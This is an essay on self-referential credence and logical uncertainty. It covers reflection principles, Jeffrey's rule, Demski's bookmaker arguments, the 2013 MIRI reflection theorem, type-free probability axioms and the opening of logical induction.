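The reasoner could make a shorter list of only the verdicts "prime" and "composite", for which it does have conditional credences. If it conditionalizes on a verdict, it treats its own thinking as a measuring instrument. This is often useful, but the reasoner then ignores everything else it noticed on the way to the verdict.

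Thinking can also change the conditional credences themselves, which conditionalization leaves fixed. Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* describes this for a kind of algorithm that learns the results of computations as it runs. Early on, conditional on certain background facts, the algorithm gives roughly even odds that a remote binary digit is a 1. Later, conditional on the same facts, it gives a probability near 0 or 1, because it has had time to compute the digit. By then it has no good answer to the question of what it would have believed if the digit had come out the other way. The doctor, by contrast, still knows after a red result what she would have believed after a green one.

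In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn avoids these problems by applying his principle only to empirical claims, and he says that his methods do not suit the epistemology of the formal sciences. He adds a backward-looking rule, under which someone who has forgotten something or drunk too much should defer to their earlier beliefs. He also holds that every change of belief is either for the better or for the worse. Suppose he is convinced today that he will be healthy next year, and tomorrow, with no new information, he is equally convinced that he won't be. He would regard that change as arbitrary, and so for the worse. But if he had spent the evening working out what some old test results implied, the change might well be an improvement, although his evidence would be the same. Thinking can therefore change credences in empirical claims too, so leaving out mathematics does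 not remove the difficulty.

### Hacking, Good and Jeffrey

Hacking's 1967 proposal lets a person treat as possible whatever she does not know to be impossible, so she has to be certain of a logical truth only once she knows that it is one. A calculation then rules out possibilities, much as an observation does. Suppose a bettor has credence 0.1 that a remote digit of pi is a 7, and it is a 7. For 10 cents, she sells a bookmaker a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. The bookmaker is bound to gain 90 cents, so by the usual definition the bettor has accepted a Dutch book. But neither of them can know this without computing the digit, so Hacking's proposal permits her credence until then. The requirement is weak, however, because before the calculation it permits a credence of 0.9 as readily as one of 0.1.

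The statistician I. J. Good wrote about "evolving" probabilities, which he later called "dynamic", that change through calculation rather than new empirical information. In computer chess, one of his examples, the rules and the position already determine whether White can force a win, but a program can reasonably change its probability of a win as it looks further ahead.

Richard Jeffrey was not mainly concerned with logic. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, describes Jeffrey's work as a reaction against the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who held that there is no probability without certainty. For Lewis, a person's uncertain beliefs had to rest on evidence of which she was certain. But someone who sees a cloth in dim light may become 80% confident that it is red without being certain of any statement about how it looked. Jeffrey's rule for such cases says how a new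 credence c in one claim, A, should affect the credence in another claim, B:

P₁(B) = c × P₀(B | A) + (1 − c) × P₀(B | not A)

The rule works equally well if the new credence in A comes from a calculation. Suppose a quick method raises a reasoner's credence that the number is prime from 0.45 to 0.8. The reasoner also thinks a friend's program has a 0.9 probability of accepting the number if it is prime and 0.2 if it is not. The reasoner's credence that the program will accept should then rise from 0.515 to 0.76.

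Jeffrey's rule assumes that the 0.9 and the 0.2 stay the same. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey similarly notes that ordinary conditionalization is right only if learning the evidence does not change how relevant it is to other claims. Thinking often changes that relevance. While testing the number, the reasoner might realize that the friend's program rejects many primes, and then the 0.9 would have to change as well.

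Jeffrey did not regard his rule as the only alternative to conditionalization. He wanted a theory that allowed for every kind of learning, including changes of mind that a person cannot trace to any particular evidence. He called this view radical probabilism, and says in *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae* that it grew out of his teenage logical positivism. One worry is that this view lets people believe whatever they like. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) defends Jeffrey against one version of this worry, which is that he cannot consistently treat probabilities as subjective and some judgments about them as better than others.

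### Skyrms and the black box

Skyrms shows that one can demand coherence over time without assuming anything about how beliefs change. In his opening example, an apple costs $1 today and an orange costs $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1, and an apple will cost either $1 or $2. A trader can sell one orange today for $3, to be delivered tomorrow, then buy two apples for $2 and keep the remaining dollar. Even if apples cost only $1 tomorrow, she can sell one to buy the orange she owes, and she will still have the other apple and the dollar.

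The trader can do this because today's prices lie outside the range of tomorrow's possible prices. Skyrms then replaces the fruit with tickets that pay $1 if some claim is true. The prices of these tickets are credences, so today's credences must lie within the range of tomorrow's possible credences. The argument makes no assumptions about how the credences change overnight, so it applies to a calculation as well as to an observation.

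If the market also trades tickets on tomorrow's credences, the full reflection principle follows from this, much as it followed from van Fraassen's range form. The principle becomes a condition on the change in credence, whatever caused it. A reasoner could apply Jeffrey's rule perfectly every time and still violate this condition by expecting its credence that the number is prime to rise.

Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) connects this condition with ordinary conditionalization. He proves that one can represent a move from a present credence function to a set of possible later ones as conditionalization exactly when they satisfy a general form of the reflection principle. Suppose the reasoner with the large number plans to correct its verdicts, and will therefore move from 0.45 to either 0.8 or 0.1, with equal probability. Its credences will then change just as if it were conditionalizing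 on the result of a test that comes out positive for 8/9 of primes and 2/11 of composites.

*Reflection* (2017), a chapter of Huttegger's book on rational learning, derives the reflection principle only for learning events and excludes belief changes that have other causes. Besides the arguments from bets and from accuracy, it gives one from the value of information: a person should not expect learning to make their decisions worse. To apply the principle to its next hour of thought, a reasoner therefore has to judge whether that thought will be a learning event.

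Skyrms also assumes that everyone eventually finds out the truth and settles all the bets, "perhaps on Judgment Day". This is a substantial assumption in mathematics, because some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the accepted axioms. Skyrms mentions intuitionists, who may not accept that such a day must come, even in principle. Their credences can therefore be coherent without obeying the classical laws of probability. This is less of a problem for credences about tomorrow's credences, because tomorrow's prices will settle those bets.

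His argument also needs a list of possible future prices, which is a problem for claims like "this number is prime". If the number is composite, it is strictly impossible for a ticket on its being prime to pay out, so the only coherent price today is zero. A credence of 0.45 is coherent only if "possible" means, as it did for Hacking, that the reasoner has not yet ruled the claim out.

### Demski's bookmakers

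Demski restates radical probabilism for reasoners that change their minds by computing. The restatement requires that no bookmaker be able to exploit the reasoner. This requirement replaces the assumptions that the reasoner becomes certain of what it observes, that its conditional credences stay fixed, and that only observations can change its mind.

There is a well-known Dutch book against people who violate conditionalization, but Demski argues that the bookmaker has to know how the reasoner will update, and it is no surprise that a bookmaker who knows more than his customer can take the customer's money. The Dutch book therefore shows only that a reasoner that knows how it will respond to evidence should conditionalize or, if the evidence is uncertain, use Jeffrey's rule. It does not apply to a reasoner that cannot tell where its calculations will lead.

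The expectation form of reflection survives because its Dutch book requires the bookmaker to know less. The reasoner with the large number has a present credence of 0.45 and an expected later credence of 0.50. It will pay 50 cents today for a certificate that pays out its later credence in dollars, and it will sell a $1 ticket on the number being prime for 45 cents. A bookmaker sells it the certificate and buys the ticket. Once the reasoner has thought, the bookmaker owes it the value of the certificate, and he raises exactly that amount by selling the ticket back to it. He keeps 5 cents whatever the reasoner concludes. One reader objected that the bookmaker should not be allowed to know how the reasoner will update. Demski answered that the bookmaker needs to know only what the reasoner now expects, which he can learn from its present credences.

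Demski argues that credences must eventually settle down because a bookmaker could exploit a reasoner whose credence in a claim keeps swinging below 0.4 and above 0.6. The bookmaker buys a ticket whenever the credence is low and sells it back whenever it is high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. Readers had a better objection, that the bookmaker doesn't know the credence will swing back and may be left with a losing ticket. Demski's argument for calibration has a similar weakness. If claims that a reasoner holds at 80% come true 90% of the time, a bookmaker can profit in the long run by buying tickets on them at 85 cents, but he can lose on any one ticket.

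Demski accepted that the argument about swings fails if a bookmaker must be guaranteed a profit, and pointed to other proofs. In Skyrms's proof, if a reasoner satisfies reflection every day, its credences form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is always its present value. Under standard assumptions, a martingale converges. Logical induction, described in a later section, instead lets bookmakers take some risks.

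In traditional betting arguments, the bookmaker may know the reasoner's present credences but not the outcome of the bet or the reasoner's later credences. Demski conceded that this rule makes little sense for logical claims, since the outcome and the later credences may both follow from things the bookmaker already knows, and a bookmaker with a much larger computer could work them out. Any betting argument about credences that change through thinking therefore has to limit how much the bookmaker can compute, and what the argument requires of the reasoner depends on that limit.

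Demski also says that a radical probabilist trusts its own thinking but would not trust beliefs that came from a psychedelic pill. When a reader asked how this follows from the theory, Demski admitted that it does not and was only the interpretation that seemed most sensible. A coherence condition cannot determine which of a reasoner's future states count as the product of thought.

Another reader suggested that a traditional Bayesian could account for this by treating the reasoner's change of mind as an event and conditionalizing on it. Demski agreed that this is possible, as Huttegger's theorem would suggest, but said the reasoner must first arrive at its new credences by some other means. Conditionalization describes the change after the fact, so the reasoner cannot use it to work out what to believe.

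### Why forecasting one's own reasoning is hard

Even without a plan for every possible thought, a reasoner can try to forecast its conclusion as it might forecast rain. Some difficulties arise because the forecast can alter the conclusion, which the next section covers. Others would remain even if the forecast had no effect on the conclusion.

A forecast of a reasoner's verdict is useful only if it takes less computation than the reasoning it predicts. If the reasoner has to go through its whole method to make the forecast, it will already have the verdict. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the general problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it, and because she is part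 of it, she also has to reason about herself. A reasoner in Emmy's position must therefore base a quick forecast on rough features, such as how often it has reached each verdict before.

This restriction already applies to ordinary logical uncertainty, since there is little point in estimating a program's output if the estimate takes longer than running the program. Weather forecasters also face a deadline, but they can meet it by buying a faster computer. A reasoner with a faster computer would usually do better to use it on the original question than on the estimate.

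A reasoner that forecasts its own reasoning also shares the faults of what it forecasts. Suppose it wants to know how reliable its verdict "prime" is, so it rechecks 100 numbers that it has called prime, 20 of which are actually composite. If it uses the same quick method, it will call all 100 prime again and find no errors. Forecasters of other things don't usually have this problem. A meteorologist may reason carelessly, but tomorrow's weather doesn't depend on that reasoning and can expose the mistake. Similarly, someone who estimates the output of an unrelated program may reason badly, but the program will not usually make the same errors.

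An outside source of answers, such as a friend who factors the numbers, would help. In an example from Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism*, someone watches the sequence 010101… and keeps assigning a probability of 1/3 to the next digit being a 1. They could see from the results that this is too low, even without noticing the pattern. But the essay warns that becoming calibrated in general is computationally difficult, however easy it looks in simple cases.

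Finally, a reasoner's past performance may not reflect its current reliability. Its record will understate that reliability if it has since learned to recognize the kind of composite number it used to mistake for a prime, and overstate it if it has started to take shortcuts. A record of weather forecasts goes out of date more slowly, because the atmosphere does not change by learning.

Part of this difficulty also arises in ordinary logical uncertainty, since a method that works well on small numbers may fail on large ones. Here, the method itself can also change between the record and the forecast, which cannot happen with a fixed program. Even a reasoner that knows its own code faces a version of this problem. Demski notes that it may trust the credences its code would produce without trusting those its computer will produce tomorrow, because something like a cosmic ray could corrupt the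 computation.

### Inner and outer expectation

A reasoner's expectation normally equals the average it would get by sampling many possible worlds from its prior, the credences it started with. Under logical uncertainty, the two can differ. *Reflective Bayesianism* calls the reasoner's own expectation the "inner" one and the sampling average the "outer" one.

Suppose a box contains $10 if a fair coin landed heads. If the coin landed tails, it contains $10 only if the large number is prime. The reasoner has credence 0.45 that the number is prime, so it expects the box to contain

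0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.45 × $10 = $7.25

Suppose the number is composite. If a computer sampled thousands of worlds, tossing the coin and running a full primality test in each, it would find $10 in about half of them and nothing in the rest, for an average of about $5. If the number were prime, the average would be $10. Neither case would give an average of $7.25, because the number is the same in every sample.

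The same thing happens when the reasoner forecasts its own thinking. If its quick method is a fixed procedure, a thousand runs on this number would all give the same verdict, so the average later credence would be either 0.99 or 0.01. Before running the method, however, the reasoner expects an average of 0.50, and under the reflection principle this expectation is compared with its present credence. The reasoner cannot find this expectation by simulating itself many times, because the first simulation would reveal the verdict.

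The distinction comes from ordinary logical uncertainty, but it matters more when an agent judges its own future choices. Demski applies it to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its plan of action using its original prior and does not revise that prior as it learns. Such an agent might still want to change how it makes decisions, even though it always picks the plan that its prior ranks highest. That plan has the best outer expectation, but the agent may not know which plan it is until it has finished calculating. It might prefer to commit now to a plan it knows to be reasonably good, or to become an agent that thinks for longer, even if it would then choose a completely different plan.

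## Credences that refer to themselves

A reasoner's forecast of its own verdict can affect that verdict, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. For example, expecting to answer "prime" might lead the reasoner to check its work more carefully, or not to check it at all. In some cases every forecast it could make would turn out wrong, and in others any of several incompatible forecasts would come true if the reasoner made it.

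### A program that does the opposite

Suppose a program called Forecast takes the code of any yes-or-no program and prints the answer that program will give. Someone can then write a program called Contrary, which runs Forecast on Contrary's own code and gives the opposite answer. (Standard techniques let a program obtain a copy of its own code.) Whatever Forecast prints about Contrary is therefore wrong. If Forecast never finishes, it prints no answer, and Contrary never finishes either.

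Anyone who knows how Contrary works can predict it by running Forecast and reversing the result. But for any program that forecasts this way, there is another program that does the opposite of what it predicts, so no single method works for every program.

Running a program and waiting always gives the right answer if the program finishes. No method that is always right can be much faster for every program. Suppose Forecast always takes at most a tenth as long as the program it is predicting. The customer rewrites Contrary so that it waits one second for Forecast's answer and says "yes" if none has appeared. If Contrary finishes within two seconds, Forecast has to print its answer within 0.2 seconds, and Contrary then has time to reverse it. Forecast can still have shortcuts for many programs, such as a program that answers "yes" to everything.

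*A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* sets out the pattern behind this argument and many like it. Suppose a table has a row and a column for each program, and each entry is the row program's answer about the column program. The diagonal then holds each program's answer about itself. Changing every answer on the diagonal produces a list that matches no row, because it differs from each row at the diagonal entry. The argument requires a rule that changes every possible answer, such as swapping "yes" and "no". Adding a third answer, "meaningless", does not block the argument, because a rule can still change "yes" to "no" and both "no" and "meaningless" to "yes".

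If a rule turns every number from 0 to 1 into a number in that range, without any jumps, it must leave at least one number unchanged. A reasoner might therefore have more success forecasting a contrary program with a credence, as long as the program's response has no jumps.

### "My credence in this sentence is below 1/2"

Let π (a label here, not the number) be the sentence "My credence in π is below 1/2". *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) compares it to the case of Alice, who is up for promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her only if she lacks confidence, and she is bad at pretending, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2.

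Suppose a reasoner is coherent and also has perfect introspection, so that it is certain, and right, about its own credences. It cannot settle on any credence in π:

- If its credence is 1/2 or more, say 0.7, it is certain of this. It is then certain that π is false, so its credence should be 0.
- If its credence is below 1/2, say 0.3, it is certain of this too. It is then certain that π is true, so its credence should be 1.

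These cases cover every number from 0 to 1. A reasoner that starts with a credence of 0.3 and keeps correcting itself will move to 1, then to 0, and alternate between them forever.

A bookmaker who knows the reasoner's credence in π can also guarantee himself a profit by trading tickets that pay $1 if π is true. If the credence is 0.6, π is false, so he sells the reasoner a ticket for 60 cents and pays nothing out. If the credence is 0.4, π is true, so he buys a ticket from the reasoner for 40 cents and collects $1. Campbell-Moore concludes that in such cases an agent should not bet at odds that match its credences.

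Alice might escape her problem by doubting what she has heard about her boss. Egan and Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person should never become convinced that she is an "anti-expert", someone whose opinions on a matter are reliably wrong. But doubt does not help with π, because the link between π and the reasoner's credence is a theorem of arithmetic. Logicians assign a number to every sentence, so statements about numbers can also serve as statements about sentences. The diagonal lemma then shows that, for any property the language can express, there is a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. If the language can express "has a credence below 1/2", it contains π.

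One could ban such sentences with a hierarchy of languages, each of which can describe only credences in sentences of the languages below it. Campbell-Moore objects that this also rules out ordinary general statements, such as "Chris is unsure about something", which covers all of Chris's beliefs, including beliefs about credences. Self-reference can also arise by accident. Suppose Smith, a candidate for prime minister, says that he does not have high credence in anything the next prime minister says today. If he then wins the election, he was unknowingly talking about his own remark.

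In 2013, the philosopher Michael Caie proposed that an agent should instead judge credences by how accurate they would be if she held them. If her credence in π is 1/2, π is false. Under the squared-distance score from Huttegger's argument, credence 1/2 in its negation then gives a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Credence 1 in the negation lowers the total to 0.25, and no other pair of credences does better. Caie's rule therefore requires her credences in π and its negation to add up to 1.5. Campbell-Moore finds that the rule can also require negative credences, or different credences in logically equivalent claims. She rejects it and suggests that the agent use her present credences to judge each possible set of credences.

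### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

Alongside Alice, Campbell-Moore describes a yoga student whose only obstacle to a handstand is self-doubt. The student will succeed if and only if her credence that she will is at least 1/2. Her forecast is self-fulfilling, and credences of 0 and 1 are both stable, meaning that each equals the probability of success that results from holding it.

Less extreme versions of the two cases show when stable forecasts exist. Suppose Alice's boss promotes her with probability 0.9 if her credence that she will be promoted is below 0.5, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. In a more gradual version, the probability is 0.9 minus 0.8 times her credence. The student succeeds with probability 0.1 if her credence that she will succeed is 0.3 or less, and with probability 0.9 if it is 0.7 or more. Between those credences, her chance of success rises steadily.

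| Forecast | Promotion, abrupt boss | Promotion, gradual boss | Handstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The abrupt boss leaves Alice with no stable forecast. If she starts at 0.3, she should move to 0.9, then to 0.1, then back to 0.9. With the gradual boss, 0.5 is stable, and she will approach it by repeatedly correcting her forecast: 0.3, 0.66, 0.37, 0.60 and so on. So a self-defeating forecast is a problem only if the response to it jumps.

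The student has three stable forecasts, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The middle one is precarious, because if she starts at 0.55 and keeps correcting herself, she will go to 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.9. She can't use evidence about her strength or balance to choose among the three, and whichever she adopts will be well calibrated. If she wants to do the handstand, she has a practical reason to choose 0.9. A reasoner that stops checking its work once it expects a certain verdict has the same problem, since its record could confirm either expectation.

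### The 2013 reflection theorem

In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász found a way to give π a stable probability. Their work came out of a workshop run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies agent foundations. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936. Tarski showed that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences, since it would then contain a liar sentence, one that is true exactly if it is not true. Some logicians respond by treating such sentences as neither true nor false, but this also leaves many sentences of ordinary interest without a truth value. Assigning probabilities to these sentences preserves more information about them.

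The system in the theorem assigns a probability P(q) to every sentence q of a language that includes a symbol for P itself. P must be coherent. In other words, there must be some way of weighting all the possible interpretations of the language so that each sentence's probability is the total weight of the interpretations that make it true. P must also satisfy a condition now known as outer reflection, for every sentence q and all rational numbers a and b:

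if a < P(q) < b, then P("a < P(q) < b") = 1

For example, if the system's credence in q is 0.7, it must be certain that this credence lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.69999 and 0.70001, but it need not be certain that the credence is exactly 0.7. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a guide to the paper, shows why the condition holds in only one direction. If the system also had to be right whenever it was certain that a credence lay strictly between two numbers, the sentence "My credence in this sentence is below 1" would produce a contradiction. The system can satisfy a slightly weaker converse. If it gives any positive probability to its credence in q being at least a and at most b, then the credence does lie in that range.

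π is equivalent to "My credence in π is below 1/2". The argument against most credences in π still works. If the system's credence were 0.6, it would be certain that its credence was above 0.59, and so certain that π was false. If its credence were 0.4, it would be certain that π was true. The argument fails at exactly 1/2 because the system is certain only that its credence is extremely close to 1/2, and remains uncertain whether it is slightly below. The system can therefore consistently give probability 1/2 to both π and the claim that its credence in π is below 1/2.

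π behaves like the boss in the table, but with an even more abrupt change. Any credence below 1/2 results in 1, and any credence above 1/2 results in 0. Because the system cannot identify a credence of exactly 1/2, outer reflection permits any result from 0 to 1 there. This fills in the jump, so a credence of 1/2 can result in 1/2.

The proof has to do this for every sentence at once. It starts with an arbitrary coherent P and collects every coherent distribution that is certain of all the true statements of the form "a < P(q) < b". At least one such distribution exists, because these statements are all true together if the symbol for P refers to P. Any mixture of two such distributions also belongs to the collection. The collections also satisfy a continuity condition. If distributions P₁, P₂, … converge to P, and members Q₁, Q₂, … of their respective collections converge to Q, then Q belongs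 to the collection for P. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some P belongs to its own collection, so it is certain of all the true statements of this form about itself, as outer reflection requires.

A proof of this kind shows that a suitable P exists but doesn't provide a way to calculate it. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* describes one that could be calculated with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever finish. No ordinary program could calculate such a P. If a program could calculate any coherent P that is certain of the theorems of a strong enough theory, then a program could also separate the theory's provable sentences from its refutable ones, which is impossible.

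The construction uses the trick behind Contrary. It searches for a proof that P will not behave in some particular way and, if it finds one, makes P behave that way. A consistent theory therefore cannot contain such a proof, so it does not rule out any behaviour that the fixed-point argument might need. This also means the theory can prove very little about this particular P. One reader thought this did not matter much, since the system could still learn about P by conditionalizing on observations of it.

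The imprecision also makes the system certain of a false claim about itself. Let G be the sentence "My credence in G is below 1". If the system's credence in G were below 1, outer reflection would make it certain of this, and so certain of G. Its credence in G must therefore be 1, which makes G false. The system is also certain that its credence in G is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows that if the system combines these certainties, it must be certain that its credence in G is below 1 by less than any ordinary positive fraction. It therefore gives probability zero to the numbers being the ordinary ones. Combining the certainties requires countable additivity, the rule that extends the addition of probabilities to infinite lists of claims. A system that adds only finitely many probabilities at a time can satisfy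 a version of the reflection condition and still believe that the numbers are the ordinary ones.

### Why the system cannot believe that it is reflective

A system can satisfy outer reflection without believing that it does. An agent that wanted to rely on its own credences might also want to be confident that it is coherent and that the reflection condition holds for all its credences. The belief that the condition holds is called inner reflection. The 2013 paper showed that a system satisfying outer reflection cannot be certain that it is reflective. A later, stronger result showed that such a system must give probability zero to the claim that it is both coherent and reflective.

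The sentence G is enough to show this. Let R be the claim that the system is coherent and reflective. Suppose R is true and the system's credence in G is below 1. By reflection, the system is certain that its credence in G is below 1. By coherence, it is then certain of G, which contradicts the supposition. So R implies that the credence in G is 1, and therefore that G is false. The system can follow this reasoning, so its credence in R can be no higher than its credence that G is false. But if R is true, its credence in G is 1, so its credence in R must be 0.

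This rules out an approach researchers had hoped to use, in which a system starts with a small credence in its own reflectiveness and raises it through repeated conditionalization. Conditionalization cannot raise a credence of zero. Löb's theorem, covered in a later section, sets a similar limit on systems that trust their own proofs.

A weaker requirement avoids the problem. It requires only that the system's average estimate of each of its credences be correct, as in the expectation form of van Fraassen's principle. For example, the system could give probability 1/2 each to its credence in π being 0.45 and being 0.55. The sentence π is true in one case and false in the other, so its probability is 1/2, the average of the two credences. A related fixed-point argument shows that a system can satisfy this requirement and be certain that it does. But every value the system considers possible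 for a credence can be wrong, as 0.45 and 0.55 are in the example.

### Axioms for type-free probability

Christiano and colleagues looked for a particular assignment of probabilities, while other researchers start from axioms and ask what a reasoner can consistently accept about its own credences. A typed theory of probability assigns probabilities only to claims that do not mention probability, while a type-free theory can assign them to any claim. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) proposes a basic type-free theory that keeps classical logic and the usual rules for adding probabilities. It also has a rule called Necessitation, under which anything the theory proves has probability 1. The theory does not assume that whatever has probability 1 is true, an assumption that would lead to a contradiction when combined with Necessitation.

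The theory is modest, but it rules out most principles of introspection as additional axioms.

| Principle | Consistent with the basic theory? |
|---|---|
| If I am certain of a claim, I am certain that I am certain of it | No |
| If I am not certain of a claim, I am certain that I am not | No |
| If I am certain that I am not certain of a claim, I am not certain of it | No |
| If I am certain that I am certain of a claim, I am certain of it | Yes |
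| My credence in a claim, given that my credence in it is x, is x | No |

The proof for the top row uses a sentence λ, "I am not certain of λ". Suppose the reasoner is certain of λ. By the principle, it is certain that it is certain of λ, and so certain that λ is false. A coherent reasoner cannot be certain of both λ and its negation, so it is not certain of λ, which makes λ true. The theory has now proved λ, so by Necessitation the reasoner is certain of λ, which is a contradiction.

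This last step works only if the principle is an axiom, since Necessitation applies only to what the theory proves. The result therefore leaves open whether the principle could be true of a reasoner that does not have it as an axiom. Cieśliński and colleagues also prove that no consistent extension of their theory can prove that everything it proves has probability 1, even though its rule of Necessitation makes this true. An extension that could prove this could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

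The bottom row is the reflection principle with no time between the two credences. Van Fraassen regarded this version as uncontroversial, but λ makes it inconsistent too. Conditional on the reasoner being certain of λ, the principle requires λ to have probability 1, but λ is false under that condition. The reasoner must therefore give probability zero to being certain of λ. This amounts to being certain of λ, so Necessitation again leads to a contradiction. A related argument shows that if a reasoner accepts the ordinary principle about later credences, and its credences will not change before some later time, the reasoner cannot be certain that they won't.

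Every counterexample is a sentence about the reasoner's own credences, so these results do not show that the reflection principle fails for claims about primes or diseases. Cieśliński and colleagues suggest that future work could examine theories that assign no probability to self-referential sentences.

They also consider a stronger theory with countable additivity. It is consistent, but it proves that some number has a certain property while also proving, for each ordinary number, that the number lacks it. They think this is almost as bad as a contradiction and reject the theory as a basis for studying credences. Countable additivity caused the same kind of trouble for the 2013 system, which suggests that the difficulty isn't peculiar to either approach.

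Campbell-Moore develops alternatives with different drawbacks. In one, a sentence such as π can have a range of probabilities instead of a single number, but some classical laws fail, so the probabilities of a liar sentence and its negation need not add up to 1. *How to express self-referential probability* argues that a principle of introspection can be consistent in this setting if it applies only to credences that the reasoner truly has. A statement about the credence in π may be neither true nor false, in which case the principle does not apply to it.

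Another approach keeps classical probability but repeatedly revises the credences. In one version, the credence in a sentence at each stage is the proportion of earlier stages at which the sentence was true. If π starts out true, its credence at the following stages is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching 1/2. But no finite stage gives a final answer, and Campbell-Moore considers it problematic to single out any stage as the correct one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors, which the next section covers, also give such sentences credences that converge on the threshold.

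### Can one predict a choice while still making it?

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who is still deciding what to do can have a credence about what she will choose. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn say she cannot, or at least should not, while James Joyce and Alan Hájek say she can. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests a weaker thesis, that nobody can always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information about the agent and no randomness in how she chooses. Contrary illustrates how this might happen if the agent can learn the prediction. Levi and Spohn's thesis is about the agent's credences about her own choice, and it applies even if she has no wish to defy a forecast.

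Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, starts from the idea that a credence should match a fair betting price. Suppose someone is choosing between tea and coffee and prefers tea. A bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she chooses tea. She can buy the ticket and then choose tea, so she should be willing to pay any price up to $10. If her credence matches that price, she is certain that she will choose tea. But Levi thinks that a person who is deliberating must regard each of her options as a serious possibility. If she is certain that she will choose tea, coffee is no longer an option, and she has nothing to decide. The same would be true of every choice, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi concludes that she should not assign probabilities to her options while she is choosing.

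In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz challenges the argument. He thinks her betting price should depend on whether she would take the bet by itself, not on whether she would take it together with choosing tea. If she has any doubt that she will choose tea, she may refuse to risk money on it. Levi replies that she controls both the bet and the drink, so there is nothing to doubt. He would allow her a credence about her choice of drink if she did not control it, but then she would not be deliberating.

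Levi considers such credences useless because they play no part in working out which option is best, and Spohn agrees. Levi does not claim that they are incoherent. Joyce accepts that they do not help to justify an action but thinks that any plausible account of free agency needs them. Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) suggests many theoretical uses for them.

The betting argument has a weakness that also appeared in Alice's case. A bet on something a person controls gives her a reason to bring it about, so her price reflects what she would do if she had the bet rather than what she expected before anyone offered it. She may have been 80% confident that she would choose tea and still be willing to pay $9.99 for the ticket. This undermines the inference from her price to her credence, though Spohn's complaint that the credence is useless would remain.

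Hájek also objects that Levi's view leaves gaps in people's credences. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes his example of someone who will choose a wine this evening and now has a credence of 1/2 that it will be red. The reflection principle requires this credence to equal the person's expected later one, which is impossible if the person has no such credence while choosing. The gaps would also spread to credences about whatever depends on the choice. Someone deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, whose wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq, could not have a credence that she will worry.

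Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common and harmless. Their example is a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now working out what it means. It would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident, but she has no new credence yet. They compare her to a satnav that is recalculating a route. One could say that she keeps the old figure on record, marked as out of date. Liu and Price think that whether to call that figure a credence is largely a matter of terminology.

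Marple is forming a belief about the butler, not choosing an action, so her case bears directly on whether the dispute carries over to conclusions. Levi's betting argument mostly does not carry over, because a reasoner testing whether a large number is prime cannot win a bet that it will conclude "prime" just by deciding to conclude it, unless it is willing to stop testing honestly. The reasoner can also use its forecast to judge whether a few more minutes of work are worthwhile. Levi would see less difference between forming a belief and choosing an action, because he thinks that an inquirer should justify a change of belief as the best option for the aims of the inquiry.

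A broader version of the thesis would have worse consequences for conclusions. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* describes the view as holding that it is irrational, while deliberating, to consider evidence about what one is likely to do. If the same applied to conclusions, the doctor who had not slept for 36 hours would have to ignore her tiredness while making the diagnosis, which is when she most needs to consider it.

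The gap in Marple's credences limits her forecasts. The two parts of a reflective probability would together determine her present credence that the butler did it, so if she has no such credence while she paces the garden, at least one part must be incomplete. Both parts can still be complete before lunch, when she knows that evidence is coming but has not started to think about it. If she wants to check her eventual conclusion against an earlier estimate of her reliability, she should make that estimate then.

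## Logical induction: a reasoner that comes to trust its later credences

An ordinary program can carry out logical induction, the method of Garrabrant and colleagues, unlike the 2013 system. The program starts with poor credences about mathematics and improves them as it computes. In the long run, it also comes to agree in advance with its later credences.

### A market in mathematical claims

The reasoner publishes a list of credences every day. Its credence in a sentence φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is also the price at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true.

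A separate program, called the deductive process, outputs a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to give sensible credences to sentences long before they appear on this list.

Traders bet against the reasoner. A trader is a program that produces an order each day, saying how many tickets to buy or sell at each possible set of prices. There are two restrictions on traders:

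- A trader must produce its order for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. This is the limit on a bookmaker's computing power that Demski's betting arguments lacked.
- The size of the order must change smoothly with the prices. A trader may not buy one ticket at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any higher price. It may buy one at 49 cents, sell one at 51 cents, and gradually move from buying to selling in between.

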